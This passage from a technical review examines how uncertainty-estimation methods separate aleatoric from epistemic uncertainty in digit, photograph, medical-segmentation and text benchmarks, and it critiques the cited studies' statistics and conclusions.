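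Feature density separated the groups almost perfectly in the ResNet-18 and did worse than softmax entropy in LeNet. Mukhoti and colleagues group VGG-16 with LeNet as unable to tell digits from clothing, but its density scored five points higher than its softmax entropy, which shows that the density of an unconstrained network can contain useful information. Its AUROC of 89% still means that it ranks about one pair in nine incorrectly, which is poor for images as different as digits and shoes.

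The ResNet-18 also differs from VGG-16 in several ways, including its residual connections, spectral normalisation and activation functions. The comparison has no ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so it shows that the combination worked but not which part was necessary. The table has no error bars. This hardly matters for a gap between 71% and 99.9%, but the differences of about a point between the softmax entropies may be due to chance.

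### Training on more digits

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. To check this, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST and averaged its scores over the test set. They also trained ensembles of five networks on the same subsets and computed each ensemble's mutual information.

| Share of training set | Softmax entropy | Log feature density | Mutual information |
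|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.741 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% | 0.658 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.830 | −1,279 | 0.029 |

As expected, feature density rose, mutual information fell by 40%, and softmax entropy showed no steady trend. The researchers describe softmax entropy as roughly constant, but its highest value is 26% above its lowest.

The enormous change in density probably comes from how the Gaussians are fitted. Dirty-MNIST has 120,000 training images, so 1% is 1,200, or about 120 per class. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 features, but a covariance matrix estimated from 120 points can describe variation in at most 119 directions. In the other directions the fitted Gaussian has almost no width, so a new digit that differs even slightly there gets an extremely low density. The same problem arises at 2%, with about 240 images per class. At 10%, each class has around 1,200 images, enough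 to estimate the matrix. Much of the rise may therefore come from having enough images to fit the Gaussians, and it gives little idea of how density changes beyond that point.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.81 between negative log density and mutual information, which they call strong. Recalculating it from the three averages in the table gives the same number, so it is based on only three points. With that few points, two unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 40% of the time. Softmax entropy and mutual information have a correlation of −0.80 in the same data, which is also weak evidence of a real connection.

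The experiment on digits also stops at 10% of the training set. Wimmer and colleagues trained on up to 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that expected entropy started high and fell in most of their tests. The flat softmax entropy in this table is therefore weak evidence that entropy scores measure only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Active learning with an ambiguous pool

Active learning is a more practical test, because a score that doesn't separate ambiguity from missing knowledge wastes labels. Mukhoti and colleagues began with 20 random MNIST digits. In each round, they added the five pool images with the highest uncertainty scores, and their labels, then retrained the network. They stopped at 300 labels, after 56 rounds.

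With a pool of clean MNIST digits, the scores needed the following numbers of labels to reach 90% accuracy. The ensembles had three networks.

| Score used to choose images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Predictive entropy of an ensemble | 185 |
| Feature density | 160 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 155 |

The researchers then switched to a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy reached 70% at 240 labels with feature density, but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy. The ensemble's mutual information also did well. The other methods did clearly worse, including the feature density of VGG-16, DUQ, and a similar single-network method, SNGP.

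Softmax entropy was already the slowest score on the clean pool, so ambiguity can't explain all of its failure on the ambiguous pool. Comparing the two ensemble scores is fairer, because they come from the same kind of ensemble and differ only by the expected entropy, which mutual information subtracts. Mutual information needed 30 fewer labels than the other ensemble score on the clean pool and was clearly better on the ambiguous pool. This is good evidence that subtracting expected entropy helps when many of the available images are ambiguous.

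However, the comparison does not include random selection, so it cannot show whether choosing images by softmax entropy was worse than choosing at random or just no better. Among 280 images drawn at random from the second pool, only about five would be clean. Some of the rest would still be useful, because in the released version of the dataset more than half of the ambiguous digits lean heavily towards one class.

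A good epistemic score should also select some ambiguous digits in this experiment, because they are unfamiliar to a network trained on only 20 clean ones. This may partly explain why feature density did much worse on the second pool. It reached 90% with 160 labels on the first pool, but only 70% with 240 labels on the second.

Near-identical copies of images may also have made the task harder. If the pool had the format of the released dataset, the five highest-scoring images in a round could all be copies of one image. Every method would waste labels on copies, but a method that favors ambiguous digits would probably waste the most.

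### Sixteen detectors on four kinds of input

Weiss and colleagues ran a broader comparison using ambiguous digits from their own generator, AmbiGuess. They trained four network architectures, five times each, on clean and ambiguous digits. They then measured how well 16 detectors separated clean digits from each of four groups of difficult images: ambiguous digits, corrupted digits, clothing, and adversarial digits, which are altered slightly to make a particular network misclassify them.

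Many of the detectors use class probabilities from a single network, from a network with dropout, or from an ensemble of 20 networks. Three others compare an image's internal activations with those of the training images in the predicted class:

- The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to those activations, allowing for their spread. It is a close relative of the Gaussians in DDU.
- The distance-ratio detector divides the distance to the nearest training image in the predicted class by the distance from that image to the nearest one in another class.
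- The kernel-density detector estimates how common similar activations are in the predicted class.

The autoencoder detector does not use the classifier and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for eight of the 16 detectors.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
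| Mutual information, dropout | 87% | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 97% | – | 83% | 84% |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 84% | – | 84% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Distance ratio | 48% | 93% | 87% | 98% |
| Kernel density | 17% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Autoencoder | 62% | 95% | 84% | 100% |

No detector was best on all four kinds of input. Softmax entropy was among the best on ambiguous digits and mediocre on the other three, while the Mahalanobis detector showed nearly the opposite pattern. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several detectors to cover all four. They left out DDU, saying that it does not produce a single continuous score, but its feature density is such a score, and Mukhoti and colleagues had already computed an AUROC from it.

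The adversarial results depend on how the attacker made the images. An attack that changes an image just enough to cause a mistake tends to make the network assign similar probabilities to two classes, which softmax entropy can detect. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could push the probability of the wrong class close to 100% and make scores like softmax entropy useless. They did not test the ensembles on the adversarial images, because the attacks target a single network.

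#### Scores that respond to the wrong group

A detector that ignored ambiguity would have an AUROC of about 50% on the ambiguous digits. The kernel-density detector had 17%, so in 83% of pairs it rated the ambiguous digit as more familiar than the clean one. Weiss and colleagues take the low values as confirmation that these detectors identify only OOD inputs. But 17% is about as far from 50% as 84% is, so the score responds strongly, but in the opposite direction, to something in these images. One possible cause is that a decoder produces smoother and more uniform digits than people do. The low scores on ambiguous digits don't cause false alarms when the detector is used as an OOD alarm.

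The 84% for the ensemble's mutual information is more awkward, because this score separated ambiguous and corrupted digits from clean ones equally well. The difference in score between ambiguous and clean digits may still be too small to matter, but only a direct comparison of ambiguous digits with clothing could show that, and this study used clean images as the reference in every comparison. The results therefore show which detectors flag each kind of difficult input, but not whether any single score can distinguish ambiguous digits from clothing.

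Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 79% on clothing images here, compared with 83% to 84% in the original Dirty-MNIST experiment. The original test should have been harder, because its in-distribution group included ambiguous digits. The two studies used different networks and training data, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. However, the gap is consistent with the argument that a single network's entropy on out-of-distribution images varies from one trained network to another.

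#### Swapping digits and clothing

Weiss and colleagues repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, using digits as the OOD images. The autoencoder's AUROC fell from 100% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reconstruct complicated images also learns to reconstruct simple ones. AUROC fell from 88% to 70% for the ensemble's mutual information, but only from 98% to 95% for the Mahalanobis detector.

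Only the roles of the two datasets have changed. A digit model's perfect score for detecting clothing can evidently depend on clothing images being more complicated than digits. Running the benchmark in both directions takes little extra work and would reveal detectors that, like the autoencoder, work in only one direction.

The Mahalanobis detector did well in both directions, which also strengthens the original Dirty-MNIST experiment's case for measuring distance or density in a network's features. The ambiguity results were less reliable for Fashion-MNIST classifiers. Softmax entropy still reached 92% on ambiguous clothing, but many of those images are unrealistic overlays of two items.

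Random variation in training was small in this study. The standard deviation over repeated runs averaged 1.5 percentage points and exceeded 5 points for only 29 of 488 results. Variation between architectures is harder to judge, because the preprint's appendix table for a simple convolutional network has exactly the same 122 averages as the main table, which is supposed to average over all four architectures. The first row for the next architecture also repeats the main table's averages, but with different standard deviations. The researchers most likely printed the overall averages in the separate tables by mistake.

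### Low-precision Bayesian networks

More recently, researchers have used the digit benchmark to study uncertainty on hardware with limited precision. A computer normally stores each weight of a network in 32 bits. Storing it in fewer bits, which is called quantization, saves memory but rounds the weight to one of 16 values with 4 bits, eight with 3 bits or four with 2 bits. Analogue machines, such as experimental processors that compute with light, are inherently imprecise, but their physical noise can supply the random draws that a Bayesian network needs.

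*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, which Klein co-wrote in 2025, measures how much rounding a Bayesian neural network can tolerate. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units and stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The researchers trained it first as an ordinary network, then as a Bayesian one with rounding applied, and drew 100 sets of weights for each test image.

The researchers rounded the stored means and standard deviations, the weights drawn from them, or both. They call rounding both "joint quantization". Rounding the stored values to 4 bits cuts their memory to an eighth. The network stores two values per weight, so it then needs 8 bits per weight, a quarter of what an ordinary 32-bit network uses. The researchers did not round the signals passing between layers or test on analogue hardware, so the results apply only to rounded weights.

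The table shows accuracy on clean digits and the two usual AUROCs.

| Values rounded | Bits | Accuracy | Clean against ambiguous | Digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 97.55% | 97.01% | 84.70% |
| Both | 4 | 97.34% | 96.16% | 86.41% |
| Both | 3 | 96.80% | 94.94% | 74.66% |
| Stored | 4 | 97.39% | 96.50% | 84.55% |
| Stored | 3 | 96.51% | 94.14% | 93.12% |
| Drawn | 4 | 97.66% | 96.20% | 75.36% |
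| Drawn | 3 | 97.26% | 95.91% | 77.93% |
| Drawn | 2 | 96.35% | 94.70% | 59.91% |

With joint quantization, going from 4 to 3 bits reduced accuracy by only about half a point, but the AUROC for digits against clothing fell by almost 12 points. The ambiguous digits and the clothing also began to mix in the scatter plot of mutual information against softmax entropy. A developer who checked only accuracy would have considered the 3-bit network nearly as good as the original. The test of clean against ambiguous digits would not have revealed much of the problem either, since its score fell by just over a point.

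Two design choices affected how well the groups separated. With 7-bit drawn weights, a network with the standard ReLU activation, which sets negative signals to zero, mixed images of clothing with ambiguous digits. SoftPlus, a smooth version of the same function, kept them apart. The researchers spaced the permitted standard deviations logarithmically because even spacing would round many small values inaccurately.

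The full-precision network is a weak starting point for OOD detection. It distinguishes digits from clothing with an AUROC of 84.70%, a result that *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* describes as very strong. Mukhoti and colleagues had cited almost the same figure, about 84% for softmax entropy, as evidence that this score could not capture epistemic uncertainty well. The papers may use different mixes of clean and ambiguous test digits, but 84.70% is far below the 99.9% for feature density.

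#### The 93.12% result

When only the stored values are rounded to 3 bits, the AUROC for digits against clothing is 93.12%, more than eight points above full precision. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that disentanglement got worse between 4 and 3 bits with this method too.

The two statements could both be true if mutual information separated the groups well but expected entropy had also become high on clothing. That would not explain why mutual information itself improved so much. If half the test digits are ambiguous, the same calculation as for Dirty-MNIST shows that the 3-bit network's overall AUROC of 93.12% means at least 86% for ambiguous digits against clothing. At full precision, the AUROC for ambiguous digits against clothing was at most 84.70%, provided that clean digits were at least as easy to separate from clothing as ambiguous ones. So if the 93.12% figure is correct,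 the 3-bit network was better at separating ambiguous digits from clothing, which is the ability it supposedly lost. The researchers show scatter plots at different precisions only for joint quantization, so readers can't check this case visually.

Elsewhere in the table, too, networks that lose more information sometimes score higher. Rounding only the drawn weights to 4 bits gives 75.36%, while rounding both the drawn and the stored values gives 86.41%. The highest AUROC on clothing in the original table, 93.34%, belongs to a network with 2-bit joint quantization whose accuracy had fallen to 10.45%. The researchers rightly crossed that result out, but it shows that a network can rank clothing above digits even when it classifies digits at about the level of guessing.

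Random selection of test images can't account for these jumps, because with 10,000 clothing images and at least as many digits, the resulting standard error for an AUROC of this size would be less than half a point. Variation between training runs could be much larger, and the paper reports neither the number of runs nor error bars. A typing error is also possible. The 11.75-point fall that supports the paper's main recommendation, to use at least 4 bits, is not much larger than the unexplained 8.57-point rise when only the stored values go from 4 to 3 bits. Until someone repeats the training with several random starting points, the 4-bit minimum is only a plausible guideline for this one small network.

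## Results on natural images, segmentation and text

Photographs, medical scans and sentences don't come sorted into clean, ambiguous and out-of-distribution groups, so researchers usually measure ambiguity by annotator disagreement and get out-of-distribution inputs by corrupting known images or taking images from another source. Early tests on photographs, such as Mukhoti and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, had so few ambiguous inputs that predictive entropy did as well as mutual information.

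Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first broad test of both kinds of uncertainty on photographs. They compared 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, where they left out DUQ because it was unstable. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles and dropout, produce several sets of class probabilities per image, and the researchers used these to compute expected entropy and mutual information. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trained a different network from scratch on CIFAR-10.

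For aleatoric uncertainty, they checked whether a score ranked photographs in the same order as the entropy of human labels. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and corrupted photographs and computed the score's AUROC for telling them apart. The corruption was mild (level two of five) but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 27%.

### Correlation between the two estimates

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two measures do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice.

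Rank correlations this high can overstate how similarly the two scores rank difficult photographs. If both scores place the same easy half of the photographs below the other half, but their rankings within each half are unrelated, the rank correlation is still 0.75. Something like this is likely on ImageNet, because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so photographs that every network classifies with confidence end up near the bottom of both rankings. With a correlation of 0.78, the two scores could therefore still rank the difficult photographs quite differently. Correlations above 0.93 allow much less difference. To reach 0.94 in the same way, the two rankings would have to match on which quarter each photograph falls in.

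The crossed tests are stronger evidence of a problem. For almost every method, expected entropy detected corrupted photographs better than mutual information did, and mutual information was notably good at ranking photographs by human disagreement. Expected entropy's advantage may be partly legitimate, because corruption can make a photograph ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. The researchers reused the human labels for the undamaged photographs and considered them valid only up to the second level of corruption. But if mutual information specifically measured unfamiliarity, it should still have detected the corrupted photographs better.

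### The best method for each task

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Detect corrupted photographs | Mahalanobis distance best, DDU worst (AUROC 0.675) |
| Rank photographs by human disagreement | almost all methods reach a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Detect wrong answers | evidential networks best, most others within 0.014 of an ordinary network |
| Decline uncertain inputs | almost all methods about equally good |
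| Give calibrated probabilities | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling best |

Evidential networks output a distribution over class probabilities in one pass. They were less accurate than the other networks, and their advantage at detecting wrong answers disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared only networks of similar accuracy.

The Mahalanobis detector had an advantage over the other methods because its last step learns from a mixture of ordinary and corrupted photographs, with the same level of corruption as the test. Ensembles overtook it at the third corruption level, and at the fourth and fifth it did worse than an ordinary network. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that it measures unfamiliarity in general.

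DDU, which uses a similar density but does not learn from corrupted images, came last. Its feature density had reached an AUROC of 99.9% on digits against clothing, but a coat differs from a digit even in overall brightness, whereas a slightly blurred dog has most of the features of a sharp one. The fine-tuning also started from a standard ResNet-50, trained without the constraint that DDU relies on. The result doesn't prove that DDU fails on photographs, but it does show that a near-perfect score on clothing is weak evidence of how well a method detects subtler changes.

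The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with human disagreement, which is desirable in an epistemic score. The researchers paired it with an ordinary network's uncertainty score, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. They recommend such pairings, in which each score comes from a different part of the network, over splitting one set of predictions into two parts.

### Whether a high correlation is a fault

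Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because networks see few ambiguous photographs in training. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by correlating the entropy of the human labels with each method's epistemic estimate. This correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and they attributed the rest to the decomposition.

These correlations could easily be too low, because ties among the label entropies reduce them, as does noise where few people labelled each photograph. On ImageNet, even the scores that best predicted human disagreement had a correlation with it of only about 0.46. An epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 therefore correlates with human disagreement about as strongly as any score in the benchmark.

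de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, go further and reject the correlation between estimates as a test. If the true uncertainties are correlated, they argue, good estimates of them must be correlated too. On ImageNet, they would take a high correlation as a sign of a good model.

Their argument shows that a correlation alone can't prove failure, but the size of the correlation still matters. Suppose each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with the uncertainty it is meant to measure, the true uncertainties have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. The correlation between the estimates is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Independent errors make the estimates less correlated than the true values, so a correlation of 0.99 would require either that the true uncertainties are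 almost perfectly correlated or that the two estimates share errors. Shared errors are more likely, because both estimates come from the same set of class probabilities.

### Changing label noise and training-set size

de Jong and colleagues instead test whether each score responds to its own kind of uncertainty and ignores the other. They call the first property consistency and the second orthogonality. Predictive entropy would pass a test of consistency alone, because it rises with both uncertainties.

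In one experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they randomly swapped the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain activity, and repeated each experiment five times. They tested ensembles and three methods that draw random weights or switch off parts of one network.

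They compared the usual entropy-based split with Gaussian logits, a method that builds on Kendall and Gal's work and has the network predict a mean and a variance for each of its raw outputs. To get the aleatoric score, they draw raw outputs around the average mean using the predicted variance, convert them to class probabilities, average these and compute the entropy. For the epistemic score, they follow the same steps but replace the predicted variance with the variance of the means across the ensemble.

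With Gaussian logits, label noise raised both scores, and the correlation between the epistemic score and the amount of aleatoric uncertainty was above 0.725. The formula largely explains this. If the average raw outputs for two classes are equal, both scores are 0.693 even when both variances are zero. The epistemic score therefore rises on ambiguous inputs even when the ensemble members agree completely.

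Mutual information did better. For ensembles, it followed changes in training-set size with a correlation above 0.95, and label noise affected it only slightly until all the labels were random, when it fell. One would expect this stability in a simple case. When a class probability is estimated from 100 labels, the standard error is 0.03 if the estimate is 0.9 and 0.05 if it is 0.5, so a variance-based score would rise with label noise. But mutual information measures the expected extra log loss, which is about 0.005 nats in both cases.

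Expected entropy failed the test because it changed with the size of the training set. Its correlation with epistemic uncertainty was about 0.6 in absolute value. De Jong and colleagues found that aleatoric scores usually rose as the training set grew, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that the scores fell for most methods when they trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. For their ensemble, expected entropy fell from 0.235 to 0.084 and mutual information from 0.161 to 0.037.

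The training schedule may explain the contradiction. De Jong and colleagues trained longer on smaller sets, so a network given 1% of the data was trained on each example 100 times as often. It could memorise those examples and become overconfident, which would make expected entropy too low. Whatever the cause, expected entropy did not stay constant in either study, so neither supports its use as a pure measure of ambiguity.

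de Jong and colleagues also trained an ensemble on ImageNet from scratch. Its mutual information passed the tests of consistency and orthogonality, but its expected entropy still failed on orthogonality. They found, too, that fine-tuned networks behaved differently from networks trained from scratch. This may have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, because networks that start from the same pretrained weights probably disagree less. It can't explain the high correlations on CIFAR-10, where training started from scratch.

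These experiments change a whole dataset and compare average scores, so a score that passes them may still fail to sort individual photographs. Random label swaps make every photograph equally ambiguous. An ensemble's average mutual information could stay steady under such swaps even if the ensemble gives a blurry photograph of a cat a higher value than a sharp one.

### Whether rankings transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

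Mucsányi and colleagues ranked every combination of method and score on 13 metrics, then compared the rankings on the two datasets. The table gives the comparison for five of the metrics.

| Metric | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.61 |
| Detecting wrong answers | 0.52 |
| Detecting corrupted photographs | 0.37 |
| Detecting photographs on which annotators disagree | 0.29 |
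| Ranking photographs by human disagreement | 0.08 |

The correlation was below 0.5 on nine of the 13 metrics, and the best method also changed on nine. Rankings for aleatoric uncertainty hardly transferred.

Some of this instability comes from near-ties. Almost all methods had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement on ImageNet, so small random differences could rearrange much of the ranking. The two tests also used different networks, starting weights and ways of collecting human labels. ImageNet-ReaL's labels often record several objects in a clear photograph rather than doubt about a single object. The unstable rankings therefore don't show that the methods themselves behave erratically. But a method's first place on CIFAR-10 gives little reason to expect it to come first on ImageNet, and a ranking on handwritten digits is probably an even poorer guide.

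Robustness to corruption also differed between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. As Mucsányi and colleagues increased the corruption on ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25%, but the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's much more varied training images may explain the difference.

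### Comparing representations of uncertainty

*probly* compares a wider range of ways to represent uncertainty. It includes ensembles and other methods that give a distribution over class probabilities, as well as credal sets, which are unweighted sets of class probabilities that are plausible under the model. For example, a credal set for a digit might allow any probability of "4" between 0.3 and 0.7.

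On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, few methods were better than an ordinary network at deciding which photographs to decline to classify. However, ensembles and CreRL, a method based on credal sets, were clearly better than the ordinary network at detecting images from two unfamiliar sources, Textures and iNaturalist. The best methods on both tasks included some that use credal sets and some that use distributions, so the choice of representation seems to matter less than how the underlying networks were built.

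Evidential networks did worse than the ordinary network at declining to classify uncertain photographs and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar ones. They had come first in the earlier benchmark at detecting wrong answers, but that score doesn't penalize a method for giving more wrong answers. When Mucsányi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers left after declining uncertain inputs, evidential networks lost their lead in that benchmark too.

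#### Active learning without an ambiguous pool

Active learning produced the most surprising results. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two collections of tabular data. They started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 in each round. On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which selects the inputs with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. Most methods didn't even beat an ordinary network trained on randomly selected examples.

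On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat margin sampling with an ordinary network. However, an ensemble trained on randomly chosen examples matched margin sampling, so most of the gain came from better predictions rather than a better choice of examples. Total uncertainty selected examples at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and consistently better on the tabular data.

This seems to contradict the experiment with 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous digits, where mutual information clearly beat predictive entropy. The pools explain much of the difference, because CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous inputs to waste labels on. *probly* also suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. Predictive entropy can waste labels when most of the pool is ambiguous, but these results suggest that removing the aleatoric part brings little benefit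 on ordinary pools and can do harm.

#### Checking predictions against human votes

*probly* also tests conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of one. The sets are larger for uncertain inputs, and the method adjusts their size so that a chosen share of them, here 90%, contains the right label. With several human votes per image, researchers can check whether each set covers at least 90% of the votes for its image.

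On the bone-fibre images in MiceBone, four conformal methods averaged about 90% coverage, but only 74% to 79% of the individual sets covered enough votes. On the synthetic images of circles and ellipses, average coverage was again close to 90%, but only 61% to 64% of the sets covered enough votes. Having few votes per image may explain some of the failures on MiceBone, but this is less likely for the synthetic images, which have about 99 annotations each. A method can therefore meet its coverage guarantee on average and still fail often on the individual inputs that people find ambiguous.

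### Medical image segmentation

In segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Experts often outline the same scan differently, and the pixels where they disagree directly show where the image is ambiguous. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) used three medical datasets with four or five expert outlines per image: lung nodules in CT scans, tumours behind the nose in MRI scans, and the optic disc and cup in photographs of the retina. The OOD images were scans altered with blur, noise and similar changes, and retina photographs from two other cameras.

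They trained 19 combinations of an aleatoric and an epistemic method. The aleatoric methods were an ordinary softmax network and three generative methods that can produce several plausible outlines for one image: stochastic segmentation networks, probabilistic U-Nets and diffusion models. The epistemic methods were ensembles of five networks, dropout, and two versions of SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. They also tested the three generative methods without an epistemic method.

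#### The entanglement measure

For each task, theory favours one score. Mutual information should be best for OOD detection, expected entropy for predicting where experts disagree, and predictive entropy for calibration. Christensen and colleagues compare the performance of the expected winner, U_c, with that of a rival score, U_i:

Δ = s × (arctan(U_c/U_i) − π/4) / (π/4),

where s is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. Δ is 0 when the two scores do equally well and positive when the expected one wins. If mutual information detects OOD scans with an AUROC of 0.80 and expected entropy reaches 0.70, Δ is 0.085.

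Δ has no common scale across tasks. On OOD detection, an AUROC of 1 against a rival at chance, 0.5, gives a Δ of only 0.41, so larger values require a rival that does worse than chance. Calibration error has no equivalent chance level to limit Δ. A positive Δ also doesn't show that a score ignores the other kind of uncertainty, since a score that responds strongly to both could still do slightly better than its rival on its own task. The researchers acknowledge that Δ doesn't measure statistical dependence and use it mainly to compare combinations on the same data.

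#### Results by task

The score that theory favours performed best in most cases. This is more encouraging than the results on ImageNet or those from ValUES, an earlier segmentation framework that often found the opposite. ValUES tested aleatoric and epistemic methods separately, whereas Christensen and colleagues combined them.

Ensembles were clearly the best at detecting OOD images. The performance of the other epistemic methods depended on the aleatoric method, especially on lung scans. If the two uncertainties were separate, changing the aleatoric method should have had little effect on OOD detection. The choice of aleatoric method affected Δ more than it affected performance for predicting expert disagreement, and it largely determined both Δ and performance for calibration.

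The table gives each combination's average rank over the three tasks, where 1 is the best of 19.

| Combination | Lung | Tumour | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, ensemble | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Diffusion, ensemble | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Softmax, dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion, dropout | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 |

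Rankings again changed between datasets. The diffusion ensemble ranked first on lung scans but in the middle on the other two datasets. Experts mostly disagreed about whether the lung scans showed a nodule at all, not about its outline, so this dataset tests an unusual kind of ambiguity. The ensemble of ordinary softmax networks was the only combination near the top on all three, and Christensen and colleagues recommend it unless the model must generate alternative outlines.

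#### When epistemic uncertainty almost disappears

In the models with an epistemic method, mutual information was always less than a fifth of expected entropy. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy, so it was almost the same as expected entropy and could add little to calibration. Multiplying mutual information by a constant before adding it did not help.

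Collapse matters less for OOD detection, which depends only on the order of the scores. Softmax models had the most severe collapse, yet the softmax ensemble was among the best OOD detectors. Mutual information can therefore still distinguish familiar scans from unfamiliar ones when its average value is small, although predictive entropy will mostly hide any such difference.

Adding up pixel scores to get one score per image can also make a large nodule look unfamiliar merely because of its size, since most of the uncertainty lies along an object's edge. Dividing the total by the length of the predicted border worked best on the lung scans, where sizes vary widely, but the choice of method mattered much less on the other datasets. An AUROC for OOD segmentation can therefore partly measure object size, a problem that whole-image classification doesn't have in this form.

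### Text

#### Training two separate scores

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) trains one part of a text classifier to predict ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) and another to predict the classifier's errors (epistemic uncertainty). The classifier first predicts intermediate concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and bases its final answer on these predictions. If three of five annotators call the comment on the food positive and two can't tell, the votes have an entropy of 0.67, and the aleatoric part is trained to output that value. The epistemic part is trained to predict how far the classifier's prediction for the concept is from the concept's label.

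The two parts share no trainable parameters. Both use the output of a text encoder that stays fixed during training, but through different projections, and a penalty keeps these projections from overlapping. Training one part therefore can't directly change the other.

The correlation between the two scores fell close to zero within 10 to 20 passes through the training data, while it stayed above 0.7 for the standard methods. The researchers sometimes add a penalty on the correlation, but report that it falls substantially even without the penalty. On MAQA*, a question-answering dataset, the aleatoric score followed the entropy of the annotators' answers throughout training. This shows that a network can learn to predict human disagreement from text, but it is not an independent test of the idea, because that part of the network is trained on annotator entropy. The method also needs several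 annotations per training example.

The target for the epistemic part is questionable. Suppose a concept applies with probability 0.6 and the classifier correctly predicts 0.6. If the label is drawn from that probability, the error is 0.4 for a positive label and 0.6 for a negative one, which averages 0.48. For a clear case with probability 0.99, a perfect prediction has an average error of 0.02. A part that learned to predict errors accurately would therefore assign high epistemic uncertainty to the ambiguous concept, even though the classifier's prediction was already correct. Low correlation between the scores is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the epistemic score measures missing knowledge.

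Mukherjee and colleagues justify the design partly by citing a proof that no score computed from a single predictive distribution can separate the two uncertainties. That proof doesn't rule out mutual information, which uses the separate predictions of an ensemble's members and not just their average.

#### Ambiguous input to language models

People often can't train or even inspect a large language model, so an ensemble is rarely practical. Lee and colleagues keep one model fixed and vary the input instead. They ask a language model to find ambiguous phrases in a question and write possible clarifications of each. They then collect answers under every combination of clarifications and group the answers that mean the same thing. For example, "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" might have two ambiguous phrases with two clarifications each, which gives four versions of the question.

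The total entropy of the answers then splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average of H(Y | x, c),

where x is the question, Y the answer and C the clarification. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. If the model gives a different, certain answer to each, the total entropy is 0.693 and all of it is mutual information. If the model wavers equally between the same two answers whichever reading it gets, the total is again 0.693, but the mutual information is zero.

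Mutual information therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty here, because the meaning of the input varies rather than the model. In an ensemble it measures epistemic uncertainty, so mutual information values from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

Lee and colleagues also divide the ambiguity among the phrases that cause it. Each phrase's share is its Shapley value, which is the average amount that clarifying the phrase reduces the entropy, taken over all possible sets of phrases already clarified. The shares add up to the total ambiguity, and a system can ask the user about the phrase with the largest share.

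They report better detection of ambiguous inputs than earlier methods on AmbiEnt and on AmbigQA, a set of questions that can have several answers. This task corresponds to separating clean from ambiguous digits in the image benchmark. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task, and the entropy that remains after clarification would be an unreliable measure for it, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

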